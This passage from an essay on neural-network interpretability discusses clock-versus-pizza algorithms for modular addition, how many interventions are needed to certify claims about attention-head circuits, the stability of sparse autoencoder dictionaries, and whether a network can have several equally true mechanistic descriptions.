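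These measurements are good evidence that one network uses the pizza method and the other the clock method, but they don't explain everything. When the clock network was reduced to one circle, its scores varied with the sum of the two numbers. The formula does not predict this, and Zhong and colleagues could only guess why it happened. Other networks used several imperfect pizzas at once, or no circles. Small changes to a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it from one method to the other, so a finding about one network may not hold for another.

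### What a finite experiment can certify

Even when a measurement separates two rivals, researchers have to decide how many trials they need. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, derive a general answer. Suppose a researcher wants a procedure that would accept a false claim with a probability of at most α. On average, any procedure that is sure to accept the claim when it is true needs at least

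ln(1/α) / D

trials. D is the average information per trial that separates the real network from the closest network in which the claim would be false, assuming the best choice of trials. If D is zero, no number of trials will do. He and colleagues give an example of two small networks, one with loops and one without, whose outputs depend on their inputs in exactly the same way. Watching inputs and outputs at that delay will never tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

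For a claim about a circuit, a trial might be an interchange intervention on some attention heads. Suppose the claim is that a certain pair of heads carries the answer in more than 90% of cases, and the true rate is 95%. Then

D = 0.95 ln(0.95/0.9) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.1) ≈ 0.0167

With α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is about 3, so the researcher needs at least about 180 trials. If the true rate is 91%, D falls to about 0.0006 and she needs over 5,000. Halving the distance between the true rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of trials she needs.

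Showing that *some* set of at most two heads suffices requires finding only one pair that clears the threshold, while showing that nothing smaller suffices requires ruling out every smaller set. He and colleagues tested both kinds of claim on language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Claims that some small set suffices needed between 32 and 45,000 interventions. Ruling out each head individually took about 1,000, and ruling out every pair took 100,000 to 300,000, because the models had between 56,280 and 165,600 pairs.

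Trying many sets on the same prompts and reporting the best one is common but much less reliable, for the same reason that the uncorrected tests on the dead salmon were unreliable. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this practice still accepted it in 38% of simulations with 100 prompts and 16% of simulations with 2,000.

He and colleagues registered 223 claims that some small set suffices, along with the expected cost of each, and certified 220 of them. For three related models that recall capital cities almost perfectly, they certified that the smallest sufficient set has exactly two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and exactly three in the 0.5-billion and 3-billion models.

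Certifying that one set suffices does not rule out others, but uniqueness can sometimes be established. On the indirect-object task, He and colleagues checked all pairs among the 144 heads in each of five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. In each model, exactly one pair carried the answer more than 90% of the time. This claim is narrower than the one about the 26-head circuit, because it concerns only which heads carry the answer at the last token, not how the model arrives at it. It also depends on the threshold, since some of the models needed three heads at 95%.

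### Better methods or several true descriptions

A realist about features can reply that disagreement between dictionaries is a fault of current SAEs, which better methods will correct. Some evidence supports this. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the entries from several runs, kept the ones most likely to reappear and trained briefly from there. The resulting dictionary was more stable and reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one. With longer training alone, about 8% of entries were still unstable even after ten billion tokens.

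But methods can converge on the wrong answer. The penalty that favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square" is the same whatever the starting weights, so every large SAE might learn the combination. Runs would then agree because they share a bias. The GPT-2 tests give reason for caution, because the SAEs with a penalty on the strengths were the most stable but reconstructed the activations less well than Top-k SAEs with similar sparsity.

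Realists can get firmer support from mathematics. Joshi and colleagues cite proofs that no method can recover hidden variables from observations without further assumptions, but they also cite some positive results. One method, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts but not others. If its assumptions hold, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. It still cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two change together in every pair. A realist who relies on such proofs has to show that the assumptions hold for the network in question, which is what Lin and Liu ask for.

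Others deny that there has to be one correct description. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different quantities but make the same predictions. They also note that several explanations can coexist if they simplify a system in different ways. For someone who only wants to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets them do so may be good enough.

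The different explanations may also describe a model at different levels. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a language model's algorithm stayed much the same during training, or across model sizes, while the attention heads that carried it out changed. The question of which algorithm a model uses may therefore have a more stable answer than the question of which heads carry it out.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) makes this argument about the clock and the pizza. It describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which gives the conditions under which a number's remainders determine it. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. A prime like 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, but a network can do something similar with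 numbers that are roughly evenly spaced. In one of the pizza networks, one group of neurons responds to numbers about four apart, and other groups use other spacings. Each group leaves many possible answers, which the groups together narrow to one. A clock network shows the same pattern.

Both descriptions of the pizza network can be true, since one covers how groups of neurons narrow down the answer and the other covers how a single group does its part. Which is more useful depends on the question. The shared description explains why both kinds of network need several circles. But to predict which sums will fail when only one circle is left, we have to know whether the network is a clock or a pizza.

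This reply does not cover every case in which several explanations fit. The readings of n₁ as an OR gate and as an AND gate are at the same level, and they assign different values to n₁ on the same input. If each is a claim about what later steps use n₁ for, they can't both be the whole truth. Perhaps neither is, because n₁ holds the sum of the inputs and the later step uses all three of its values.
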